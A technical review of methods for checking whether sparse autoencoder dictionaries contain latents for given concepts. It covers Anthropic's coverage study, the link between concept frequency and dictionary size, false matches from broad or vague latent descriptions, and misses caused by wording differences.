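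Under a looser rule, the word would not matter. *SAEVerbalizer* compares a new description of a latent with an existing one using a judge that answers yes if the two concepts are synonymous, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one is a subset of the other. Both Feynman descriptions would pass under that rule, and so would "physicists". This may be acceptable for comparing two descriptions of the same latent, but a coverage count using this rule would match the same latent to Feynman, Oppenheimer and every other physicist on the list.

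Accepting narrower descriptions is important because latents tend to become more specific as dictionaries grow. The dictionary with 1 million latents has one for San Francisco, which splits into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. If the rule rejected narrower descriptions, San Francisco might count as found in the small dictionary and missing from the large one. But accepting them means a concept can count as found when the dictionary has a latent for only part of it, such as the city's phone numbers.

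### Boroughs, elements and vegetables

The 60% figure for the boroughs comes from the 34-million dictionary and amounts to about 19 of the 32. Claude 3 Sonnet could list the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has many more features than they found, which even larger SAEs might extract. This is plausible, but they examined only the middle layer, and some of the model's information about boroughs may be easier to find in other layers.

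They examined four other categories in more detail: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They picked concepts whose names are single words with few other common meanings, and made sure the names ranged from common to rare. They then estimated how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data.

Coverage was closely related to frequency. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The larger dictionaries also had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive (not dead) latents. The dictionary sizes and shares of dead latents that Templeton and colleagues report give the following values.

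| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 latents | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 latents | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 latents | 65% | about 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, so it reaches concepts about 11 times rarer. The alive count is therefore better for comparing coverage across dictionaries than the total count, which can be much larger.

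When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped in a single S-shape. They give no equation for it, but a standard one with this shape is

$$P(\text{included}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c}{f N}\right)^{k}}$$

Here *f* is the concept's frequency per token, *N* is the number of alive latents, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The probability is one half when *fN* equals *c*, which was slightly below 1 in the study. For a vegetable mentioned once in 5 million tokens, *fN* is about 0.2 in the smallest dictionary, 0.5 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest. The vegetable is probably missing from the first, may or may not be in the second, and is probably present in the third.

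By the same relation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion alive latents, about 85 times as many as the largest one had. If training an SAE requires a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data would have to grow in proportion. Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature in the model.

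They also speculate about a link with Zipf's law, the observation that the *n*th most common item in a collection is often about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how common they are, starting with the most common, a dictionary ten times larger should reach concepts ten times rarer, which is close to what they found.

### How far to trust the frequency relation

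The frequency estimates are crude. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on both sides. They note that this gives false positives for "lead", since the search also counts the verb. This makes the metal look more common than it is, so if the dictionary had no latent for the metal, it would wrongly appear to be an exception to the relation. The search also misses any name followed by a comma or a full stop, which makes every concept look rarer. This second error is similar for all three dictionaries, so it hardly affects the comparison between them, but the true 50% point could easily be slightly above one over the number of alive latents.

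Because the study used names, the relation it found may not hold in the same form for the many interesting concepts, such as sarcasm, that have no single word to search for. The study also can't separate the effect of the SAE's training data from that of the model's training data, because the two were very similar.

Even so, the relation is good evidence that the matches reflect something real about the dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet described latents from all three dictionaries, so any tendency to name copper more readily than ytterbium can't explain why rarer concepts appear as the dictionary grows. Evidence that doesn't rely on a list of concepts also supports this. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes using a method called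 stitching, and finds that larger ones contain some latents that are missing from smaller ones and some that resemble latents the smaller ones already have.

A larger dictionary can score higher by chance, because with more latents to choose from, one is more likely to fit a given concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which matches latents from image models with concepts that people have labelled in pictures, includes an untrained SAE as a control. The untrained SAE's matching score still rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The Anthropic study should be less vulnerable to this effect, because the rater saw five candidates per concept whatever the dictionary's size, and the latents of an untrained SAE would seldom get a description as specific as "copper". Running an untrained dictionary through the same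 three steps would have shown whether the effect was present there too.

The relation also predicts only whether a concept has a latent, not how many it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite pattern, in which English, German, Spanish, French and Italian had fewer latents of their own than the other languages studied, even though these five made up all of the SAE training data. English accounted for 74% of that data and Italian for 3.7%. Even Italian's share is far above any threshold in the table, so the relation predicts only that each of the five has at least one latent.

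The relation suggests that capturing rare concepts would take less compute if they were made more frequent in the training data than if a giant dictionary were used. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes this approach with SAEs specialised for a single subject area. If text about London mentioned the boroughs 100 times as often as general text does, an SAE trained on it should need only about a hundredth as many alive latents to include them.

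### What the shortlist removes and what it loses

The main benefit of shortlisting latents by activation, rather than searching every description, is that each candidate has activated at least once on a prompt about the concept. This removes most matches with the wrong sense of a word. For example, a prompt about the borough of Barking and Dagenham is unlikely to activate a latent for dog noises. It also removes latents with badly wrong descriptions, such as the "rather than" latent from Li and colleagues, which is unlikely to be among the five strongest on a prompt about algorithms.

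A shorter list also leaves fewer chances for error. Under the earlier example's assumptions, cutting the list from twenty candidates to five lowers the share of absent concepts that get a false match from 64% to about 23%.

Most of the remaining false matches are latents that respond to many things besides the concept but have descriptions that make them sound more specific. A single prompt can't expose these. For example, a latent for physicists in general will activate on Feynman's name, and it passes as a match if its description includes the word "especially". For a few hand-picked latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activating texts per latent on how well they fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). This grading could have caught some of the false matches, but they do not report using it on the matches in the coverage study.

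The shortlist also adds misses that a search of all the descriptions would avoid, partly because it comes from a single prompt. Templeton and colleagues write that the strongest latents on a prompt often relate to syntax, punctuation or specific words. So when they were looking for particular latents, they used several prompts on the same subject and kept only latents active on all of them. They often also dropped latents that were active on "negative" prompts about other subjects. Their account of the coverage study mentions neither precaution.

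The second cause is using a single token. One latent in the smallest dictionary responds to California, but it activates most strongly on the text after the word "California" and less on the word itself, so it might not be among the top five latents for a prompt ending in "California". Multi-word names have a related problem. The paper doesn't give its prompts for the boroughs, but if they ended with the name, the last token for Richmond upon Thames and Kingston upon Thames would come from "Thames", and latents for the river could take some of the five places.

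The cutoff of five is the third cause. Up to 300 latents are active on an average token, so the procedure ignores nearly all of them, and activation strength is an imperfect guide to relevance. In a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the most effect on the answer, but ranked 70th and 97th by activation across the prompt. This case is harder than the coverage study because the prompt names neither the team nor the state. Recording the rank of each matching latent would be the simplest way to find out how much the cutoff mattered. If hardly any matches ranked fourth or fifth, a longer shortlist would probably have added little.

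### Later changes to the procedure

Later work has mostly changed the procedure, and some of the changes improve the ranking. *MAxBench* (2026), a test of methods for locating concepts in language models, scores every latent by how well its activation separates examples of the concept from other examples. A latent for punctuation would rank low because it is active on both kinds of example.

Baker makes a similar correction for image generators and also replaces the fixed cutoff. Baker scores each latent by its share of the total activation on image regions showing the concept, minus its share on regions showing other concepts. The method then finds the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier perform at least 95% as well as it does with the whole dictionary. Both methods need a set of examples for each concept, whereas the Anthropic study needed one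 short prompt, and neither uses descriptions. But either ranking could supply the shortlist for a rater.

Bohacek and colleagues skipped the activation step, and their judge found a match for every category. Their 100% is not comparable with Anthropic's 60%, because the two studies used different lists, dictionaries and matching rules. A fair test of what the activation step contributes would run both procedures with the same dictionary, list and matching rule.

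*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) starts from latents instead of a list of concepts. It samples 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and tests whether each has a stable meaning. A latent passes if one concept explains at least six of its examples and no rule about surface form, such as a repeated word, is enough to explain the pattern. The result is the share of latents that pass, so a dictionary could score very well and still lack latents for most of London's boroughs.

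## False matches from vague and overbroad descriptions

Without the activation step of the Anthropic study, the result of a search depends entirely on how the explainer worded the descriptions and how the judge read them. A description can lead to a false match in four ways. It may cover more than the latent responds to, or it may be accurate but name only the category that the concept belongs to. It may be a vague phrase or a string of loosely related terms. Or it may share a word with the concept but use it in another sense. A better explainer would prevent some of these errors but not others.

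### Four kinds of false match

A description can be broader than its latent and still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's earlier work, a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" got a high score. If "stopping" is on the concept list, a judge will probably accept that description as a match, although the unit does not respond to stopping in general.

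An accurate description can also lead to a false match. Suppose a latent activates on Camden, Greenwich and every other part of London, and the explainer correctly describes it as "locations in London". The false match occurs when a judge then matches the latent to the concept "Camden" in particular.

Vague descriptions are harder to judge because it is unclear what they exclude. *SAEVerbalizer* gives the example of a latent that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its most strongly activating word is always "forever". Each adjective adds another chance for a match, so the concepts "endurance" and "eternity" might both count as found because of a latent that seems to track one word.

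Phrases such as "technical terms" cause a similar problem. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) compares two latents from one Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Neuronpedia describes one as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and the other as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". Their directions are very different, and the paper's own tool describes them much more narrowly, the first as code for the styling and layout of web pages and the second as code that fills databases or changes their structure. Either Neuronpedia description could match dozens of entries on a list of computing concepts.

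A shared word can produce a false match. For example, when Yan and colleagues searched SAE Semantic Explorer for "fox", they kept getting Fox News latents. The tool compares the bare word with each description, so nothing in the search indicates that the user means the animal.

This may be less of an error than it appears. On the tool's map of latent directions, the nearest neighbour of the Fox News latent was one for "wolf", which would be surprising if the Fox News latent responded only to the television channel. Possibly it responds to the word "fox" in general, and the explainer's examples happened to come mostly from news text. Yan and colleagues do not report a test of this, but running the latent on a few sentences about foxes in the woods would be an easy check.

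### What one broad latent does to the count

Accurate category descriptions can distort the count most, because a single one can match every concept in the category. Take an invented dictionary with 12 latents that each respond to one London borough, plus one latent for "locations in London". All 13 descriptions are accurate. With a strict rule, which requires the description to name the borough, coverage of the 32 boroughs is

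$$\frac{12}{32} = 37.5\%$$

Under a lenient rule that also accepts broader descriptions, the London latent matches all 32 boroughs. This one latent, out of 13, raises coverage by 62.5 percentage points to 100%.

The effect does not depend on the length of the list. If the list also had 100 chemical elements and 100 animals, three latents described as "locations in London", "chemical elements" and "animals" would be enough to cover all 232 concepts. With a lenient rule, the count therefore mostly measures whether the dictionary has a latent for each category, which even a small dictionary probably does. This may partly explain why Bohacek and colleagues' judge found a match for every category.

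The other kinds of false match usually do less damage individually. A homonym like "fox" adds one concept, as does the "stop" description. But a large dictionary may contain many of these matches, and they are harder to notice. Anyone who sees the same London latent listed against 32 boroughs will suspect a problem, but a match between "stopping" and a description about "stop" looks fine.

### Why explainers write broad descriptions

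Explainers receive little text on which the latent is inactive, so they have little evidence against a broad description. Forty snippets containing "don't stop" fit the descriptions "the phrase 'don't stop'", "the word 'stop'" and "encouragement to continue" equally well. Only a snippet that contains "stop" without activating the latent would rule out "the word 'stop'". Asking for a short answer adds to the problem, because the qualification that would make a description accurate also makes it longer.

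Language models may also tend to generalise too far. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for which tokens activate a latent. They note that it over-generalised from the most salient tokens. It wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of latents, but only 26% of the latents had a rule that reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on new tokens.

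### Why the scores let them pass

Gao and colleagues explain the high score for "stop" in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description covers. Precision is how often the latent activates on texts that the description covers. A broad description has good recall but poor precision, and the score OpenAI used for neurons depended mostly on recall.

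The detection score has the same weakness when the inactive snippets are random. Suppose that, in a million snippets, "stop" appears in 1,000, and the latent activates on 100 of those and no others. The description "the word 'stop'" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. If the test uses 100 activating snippets and 100 random inactive ones, there is about a 91% chance that none of the inactive ones contains "stop". In that case, a judge who relies on the description will get every snippet right, and the description will score 1.0.

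If the latent were ten times rarer, precision would fall to 1% and the score would still be about 1.0. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because latents become sparser and more specific. This is a problem for coverage counts because larger dictionaries are also the ones expected to contain the rarer concepts.

They considered it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 as the judge, so they tried descriptions made of short token patterns with wildcards. Their method cuts each text that activates the latent down to the shortest ending that still activates it, then checks which tokens it can replace without losing the activation. The pattern for one latent had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.56, so its errors were mostly omissions. Such patterns can capture "don't stop", but they poorly express concepts like "London borough", which have no fixed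 wording.

The letter study by Zhang and colleagues shows that a suitably chosen test can hide problems. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 single tokens to find the latent corresponding to each letter of the alphabet. For the letter *b*, for example, they took all tokens beginning with *b* and found the most selective latent that activates on at least 70% of them. Because the set of tokens is fixed, they could check each description against every token, which is impossible with ordinary text.

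The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter. In 55%, it activated on nearly all tokens beginning with the letter, but also on so many others that its full set of tokens was typically 2.7 times as large as the set beginning with the letter. Many of the extra tokens have the letter near the start. For example, the latent for *b* also activates on "getBean" and "listBox".

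Zhang and colleagues then compared several descriptions of these wider latents. On a held-out sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, the rules written by the language model scored 0.73, and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. A researcher choosing by score would have picked the broadest description. But on the whole vocabulary, every description had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.55 to 0.65, so none was accurate and the broadest was not clearly better than the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the balanced sample, which does not penalise broad descriptions.

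This study covers only spelling and isolated tokens, and Zhang and colleagues added some of the comparisons after seeing their first results. Latents for boroughs or animals may match the human concepts more closely, although few concepts are more clearly defined than letters. If explainers described these latents with phrases such as "words beginning with *b*", searching the descriptions would make an SAE appear to cover most of the alphabet, even though very few of its latents match a letter closely.

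In that case the description would be narrower than the latent, which may also be true of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online post, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the bridge is a good description for less than 10% of the latent's activations. One reader replied that strong activations should count for more because removing them affects the model more. A researcher therefore has to decide which activations a description must fit before calling a match false. The post suggests ignoring those below about half the maximum, and by that standard the Golden Gate Bridge match would probably be correct.

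### Filtering by score does not certify a match

Searching only latents whose descriptions score above a threshold, such as 0.8, would remove some bad descriptions, but two recent results suggest that a high score is weak evidence for a match.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn much less. In one, the decoder directions stayed at random values, and in another, they could move only slightly from random starting values. In the third, the encoder patterns were random, so training could adjust only the point at which each latent switched on and what it added to the sum. Descriptions of these baselines' latents averaged 0.87 on automated scoring, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A cut-off low enough to keep a typical latent from a fully trained SAE would also keep most of the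 baselines' latents.

The baseline descriptions could still be correct despite this result. Only part of each baseline was random, and the SAEs processed real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, so a latent with a random direction could still respond consistently to a certain kind of text. If such a latent activates only on Camden, "Camden" is a true description of it. The comparison undermines the further claim that a well-described latent is a unit the model itself uses. The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so the gap of 0.03 could be somewhat larger or smaller in another.

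*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored Neuronpedia results from a test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given a snippet with some words marked and uses the latent's description to decide whether those words are the ones that activate it. For 500 random GPT-2 small latents, a rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that were given the descriptions reached 0.838.

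The rule probably works because Neuronpedia centres its snippets on the activating word. The language models did worse than the rule, so they weren't fully exploiting it, and their scores may well largely reflect the descriptions. But since someone can pass the test without a description, passing it doesn't guarantee that a description is specific.

### Many latents with the same description

Broad wording also causes many latents to share one description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 latents. About 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other.

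McCann measures how far a label identifies a latent using the formula

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_{a} \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Here *N* is the number of latents and *n* is the number that share label *a*. The first term is the information needed to pick out one latent, 9.50 bits for 722 latents. The second is the information still missing after reading the label, on average 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents. The labels therefore provide 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total.

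These figures probably exaggerate how often latents in an ordinary dictionary share a description. The labels come from Sparse Feature Circuits, which traced how latents work together on particular tasks, so its latents are much less varied than a random sample would be. The 15 most common labels cover 326 of the 722 latents, and all 15 are about grammatical number or gender, such as "plural subjects" or "she".

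The sample also combines two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and many separate dictionaries. McCann writes that the "plural nouns" latents span 18 layers, but according to the caption of the accompanying table, the 18 are combinations of a layer and a model component. Either way, the average is about six latents per location, so a coverage count for one dictionary would find perhaps six latents with this label, not 101. The totals don't quite add up. McCann lists 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747, and mentions only one duplicate. The missing 24 or so are too few to change the overall picture.

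It's also unclear how well the result carries over to descriptions written by language models. McCann expects these to repeat even more often but did not test this. The human labels averaged three words, and many Neuronpedia descriptions are two or three times as long, so exact repeats may be less common, but near repeats do occur. He et al. took 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often latents with very different directions had similar descriptions. The rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 6.66% for those written by Claude. This measure differs from McCann's but better reflects what a search would encounter.

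Shared descriptions matter little for a coverage count. If "plural nouns" is on the concept list, it counts once whether one latent matches it or six. But the researcher can't tell from the descriptions which latent to study, and some of the differences between the latents may be important. The people who labelled the "plural nouns" latents added notes to some of them, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", which a search of the labels alone would miss. By contrast, with "locations in London", it is clear which latent matched, but the total is far too high.

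One of McCann's proposed corrections would therefore be wrong for this purpose. It divides a description's detection score by the number of latents that share the description. The score of a "plural nouns" latent would drop from 0.95 to about 0.009, although the dictionary almost certainly covers plural nouns. The London latent, whose description is unique, would keep its full score.

### Testing descriptions against close negatives

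The most direct remedy for a description that is broader than its latent is to test it on sentences that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the latent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects such sentences by similarity and reports that they are more effective at showing that a description is wrong, and that using them exposes biases in existing methods.

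In the "stop" example, if all 100 inactive snippets contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't", a judge using the broad description will accept them along with the activating snippets. Its balanced accuracy then falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge using the description "the phrases 'don't stop' and 'can't stop'" would still score close to 1.0.

Ma and colleagues also split each description into separate components, partly because one latent may respond to several unrelated things, and refine it step by step with a tree-based method. They report that both changes improve description quality. Separate components should also make matching easier. If the description of the "don't stop" unit had one component for the word "stop" and another for the words that must come before it, a judge could see that "stopping" covers only the first.

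McCann's other proposal, the discrimination score, takes its negatives from other latents. For each latent *f*, it finds the *k* latents that activate on the most similar set of texts. For each of these neighbours *g*, it collects pairs of texts: one, *t*⁺, that activates *f* but not *g*, and one, *t*⁻, that activates *g* but not *f*. A judge who sees only the description of *f* estimates how likely *f* is to activate on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the right text the higher estimate:

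$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^{+}) > J(t^{-})\big)$$

A description that fits *f* and its neighbours equally well scores about 0.5. If a dictionary had separate latents for plural nouns in algebra and plural nouns in news reports, the label "plural nouns" would fail on both. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score. That is a lot for a million latents but reasonable for the few hundred that match a concept list. McCann has not run the method, so there is no evidence yet about how well it works.

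Neither test would reject the description "locations in London" for a latent that responds to all of London. Close negatives might be sentences about Paris or Manchester, which the description would correctly exclude. It would also exclude texts about Leeds, which would activate a neighbouring latent for British cities but not the London latent. The description therefore deserves a high score, but that score has no bearing on whether the latent should count as a match for Camden.

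### Training an explainer to be specific

He and colleagues trained an explainer, SAEExplainer, to write narrower descriptions, rather than testing finished ones. It receives a latent's direction and proposes several descriptions. Another language model then writes texts to fit each description, and the researchers run these through the model under study to see how strongly the latent activates. The training favours descriptions whose texts produce strong activations over plausible ones whose texts don't. After one round, they repeat the process with the improved explainer.

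One example is a Gemma 2 9B latent that Neuronpedia describes as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written to fit that description, about a button in a web page, gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence based on it gave 135.54, compared with a maximum of about 81 in Neuronpedia's records for this latent. With the original description, the latent would probably have been falsely matched to "web development" on a concept list.

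In another example, OpenAI's GPT-5 described a Llama latent as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. SAEExplainer described the same latent as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles gave an activation of 12.44, about four times the recorded maximum. So even a strong general-purpose explainer can describe a whole grammatical category when the latent responds to one word.

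Descriptions also became narrower over the training stages. For one latent, the explainer first wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts based on this description triggered the latent. After two rounds, it described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including whether the ships were cancelled, and all of the texts based on the new description triggered the latent.

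He and colleagues also tested this at a larger scale, on two layers of each of three models. Texts based on Neuronpedia's default descriptions triggered the latent between 16% and 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for SAEExplainer's. The share of latents with very different directions but similar descriptions fell from 15.92% with the default descriptions to 3.74% with SAEExplainer's. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came much closer to SAEExplainer's results than the default ones did, which suggests that a stronger explainer would also help.

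The figures for the default descriptions are low, even though most of the well-described latents that Tian and colleagues tested activated on close imitations of their examples. The likely reason for the difference is that the texts here were written from the description alone, which can omit a detail that an imitation would preserve. A coverage count also relies only on descriptions, so He and colleagues' figures are more relevant to it.

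During training, SAEExplainer rewards a description according to the strongest activation that any of its texts produces. A fairly broad description can therefore get a high reward if one text happens to contain the trigger, and the training doesn't directly penalise texts that fit the description but fail to activate the latent. A description could also get a high reward by listing several likely triggers, as the one for Dart does. The test sentence for the "Hates" description contained both film titles and the word "hates", so it can't show whether the latent needs both. If the latent also activates on "she hates Mondays", a match with "film titles" would be false. It would be useful to add tests with close negatives to the reward.

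### Filtering out vague wording

It is easier to remove vague descriptions than to repair them. SAEVerbalizer, which also trains a model to describe latents from their directions, filtered its training data to keep only reliable descriptions. A language model gave each Neuronpedia description three scores: how coherent the pattern in the activating examples is, how specific the description is, and how consistently the examples support it. The training set included only latents that met a minimum standard.

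The specificity score is the most useful one for a coverage count. Filtering on it would probably remove latents with descriptions like "technical terms", which the other two scores might keep because the texts that activate those latents may well share a pattern and fit the description. But filtering can't do much about accurate category descriptions such as "locations in London", which are specific about what they cover. It might also remove the only latent for some concept, so it reduces false matches but adds misses. A reasonable compromise is to report the count before and after filtering.

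The study did not measure how many false matches its filter prevents, and there is some reason to doubt a language model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model whether the tokens on which two latents activate together captured what the latents had in common. The model said yes in 38% of the cases where a rule described the shared tokens well and in 37% of the others, so its answers did not predict whether a description would hold up on new tokens. SAEVerbalizer's filter uses simpler questions, so it may do better, but researchers should check a sample of its decisions against activations before using it.

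### Limiting the credit for each latent

Better descriptions don't solve the category problem, so the matching rule has to. The strict rule is the simplest solution, but judges don't always follow it, and for some concepts the line between a broad and an exact description is unclear. Limiting how many concepts each latent can count for gives some protection in those cases.

There is a theoretical argument for matching each latent to at most one concept. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and point out that a latent activates on only one set of inputs. It therefore can't exactly match two concepts that apply to different inputs. If the London latent counts as a match for both Camden and Greenwich, at least one match must be inexact. The exception is a list that includes the same concept under two names, and the researcher should merge such entries beforehand.

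With a limit of one, the invented dictionary gets credit for the 12 boroughs with their own latents and for one more through the London latent. Even if the judge is lenient, coverage is then

$$\frac{12 + 1}{32} \approx 40.6\%$$

This is only slightly above the strict figure of 37.5%. A limit of three would give 15 out of 32, or 46.9%. The program should use a standard matching algorithm to find the assignment that covers the most concepts. Otherwise it might use the London latent for Camden, leave the Camden latent unused, and report a figure that is too low.

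The limit works less well in a large dictionary because each broad latent can still add one false match. A dictionary with millions of latents might have separate ones for London transport, London property prices, British place names and so on, and twenty of these would be enough to bring coverage back to 100%. It helps to publish, next to each match, how many other concepts the latent matched before the limit was applied. This takes no extra judging, and a latent that matched all 32 boroughs almost certainly represents the category.

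## Misses from differences in wording

The stricter rules and filters that remove false matches also cause misses, which are harder to notice. A researcher can read the list of matches and question the odd ones, but a miss does not appear in the list, so it looks the same as a concept the dictionary lacks.

### Seven kinds of miss

The table gives one example of each kind. The war example paraphrases a real latent, and the others are invented. Word match here uses only the concept's own name. The judge uses the strict rubric and rejects descriptions that are broader than the concept or only associated with it.

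| Reason for the miss | Concept | Description | Rules that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or technical name | heart attack | "myocardial infarction and its treatment" | Word match |
| Different word form | boredom | "feeling bored in long meetings" | Word match |
| Surface tokens instead of meaning | apologies | "the words 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" | Word match, probably the judge |
| One level up or down | violins | "string instruments" | Word match, the judge |
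| Second meaning left out | tides | "brands of laundry detergent" | All three |
| Inputs described, but the concept concerns outputs | war | "competition between businesses" | Probably all three |
| No usable description | ytterbium | none | All three |

A better search can find the latents for heart attacks and boredom, because their descriptions express the concept in other words. The descriptions for tides, war and ytterbium don't mention the concept at all, so finding those latents would require new descriptions.

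A latent for apologies will often activate on "sorry", and the explainer may describe it by only listing the words marked in its snippets. This description is accurate but incomplete, because a judge can't tell from it whether the latent would also activate on "the sorry state of the roads". A strict judge should probably say that the description doesn't match the concept of apologies, although here that is a miss.

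Given snippets about violins, an explainer may write "string instruments" even if the latent does not activate on cellos. The judge is right to reject that wording, since it would fit a latent for the whole string section equally well. Descriptions can also be too narrow. If most of the snippets for a dog latent come from a farming website, the explainer may write "border collies herding sheep". This would still count as a match under the rule in Anthropic's study, which allowed narrower descriptions, but not under a rule that requires an exact match.

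Whether the tides example is a miss depends on the definition. Suppose the latent responds both to the sea's tides and to Tide, an American detergent, and the explainer's snippets came mostly from shopping pages. A researcher who accepts a latent with two clear meanings would call this a miss, but one who requires a single meaning would say that the latent singles out neither concept. As with breadth, it is best to decide this before searching.

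### The vocabulary problem

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose in five areas where a computer user has to type the right term. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. A system that accepts only one designer's word for each thing will therefore fail on most first attempts.

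The same four researchers, all at Bell Laboratories, had described four such experiments in detail in *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983), a special issue of the Bell System Technical Journal. In one, 48 secretarial and high school students told an imagined typist how to make corrections marked on a page. In another, 337 university students described 50 common things, such as a calculator or a robin, without naming them. Thirty homemakers gave categories for items from a swap-and-sale bulletin board, and 24 cooks chose index words for 188 recipes.

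The researchers reduced most answers to a single main word, such as the verb in an editing instruction, and then measured agreement with a statistic called the repeat rate. If *N* people name the same thing and *n* of them use word *i*, the chance that two of them picked at random used the same word is

$$r = \sum_i \frac{n_i\,(n_i - 1)}{N\,(N - 1)}$$

Suppose ten cooks each choose one word to index the same recipe, and four choose "chicken", three "stew", two "French" and one "wine". The probability that two cooks picked at random chose the same word is (12 + 6 + 2 + 0)/90, or about 0.22. Even the most popular word, "chicken", matches the choice of only four of the ten cooks.

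In the next table, the second column gives the repeat rate. The later columns give the chance that a system recognizes a user's word if it stores only the most popular word, three words chosen as people would choose them, or the three most popular words.

| What people named | Two people agree | Most popular word | Three typical words | Three most popular words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kinds of text correction | 11% | 19% | 30% | 42% |
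| 50 common things | 12% | 26% | 28% | 42% |
| 64 items for sale | 14% | 26% | 34% | 45% |
| 188 recipes | 18% | 31% | 45% | 58% |

Choosing words more carefully helps, and knowing several words helps more, but even the three most popular words fail about half the time. Expertise didn't help. Two expert cooks writing for other experts chose the same first word 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two novices writing for novices. Even the same student, describing two examples of the same correction, used the same main verb only 34% of the time.

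An explainer and the author of a concept list are in a similar position, because each chooses words without seeing the other's choice. The figures probably don't carry over, because many listed concepts have one standard name, such as "Camden", and any of the several words in a description may match. If a language model wrote both the list and the descriptions, shared wording habits may raise agreement further. Concepts without a standard name, such as "reluctant agreement", are probably closer to the text corrections.

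The students' inconsistency may be more relevant than the disagreement between people. An explainer that describes the same latent twice, from different snippets, could easily use "boredom" the first time and "tedium" the second. A word match for "boredom" would then find only the first description.

Another result in the Bell System Technical Journal report supports using judges rather than word matching. The researchers gave 25 other people the students' full descriptions of common things and asked them to guess what each one described. The guesses were right about 80% of the time, although the first words of two descriptions of the same thing agreed only 12% of the time. A judge who reads a whole description can use information that a search for one word misses.

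The students also often changed the level of detail. About 60% of the descriptions used a broader category, sometimes narrowed down with details, and about 20% gave examples, such as makes of motorcycle for "motorcycle". The ban on using the thing's name must have encouraged this, so explainers probably do it less.

### Word forms and synonyms in a study of emotions

Presa and de Oliveira (2026) ran into two of these problems in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, when they looked for latents that make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write about particular emotions. They used a published list of 27 emotions, from admiration to surprise.

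The first search pattern for emotion words used word beginnings such as "bor", "conf" and "excit", followed by `\b`, which marks the edge of a word. As a result, `bor\b` matches only the complete word "bor" and misses "bored", "boredom" and "boring". This mistake led to undercounts for 7 of 12 emotions, and the output would not have revealed it because a pattern that matches nothing doesn't produce an error.

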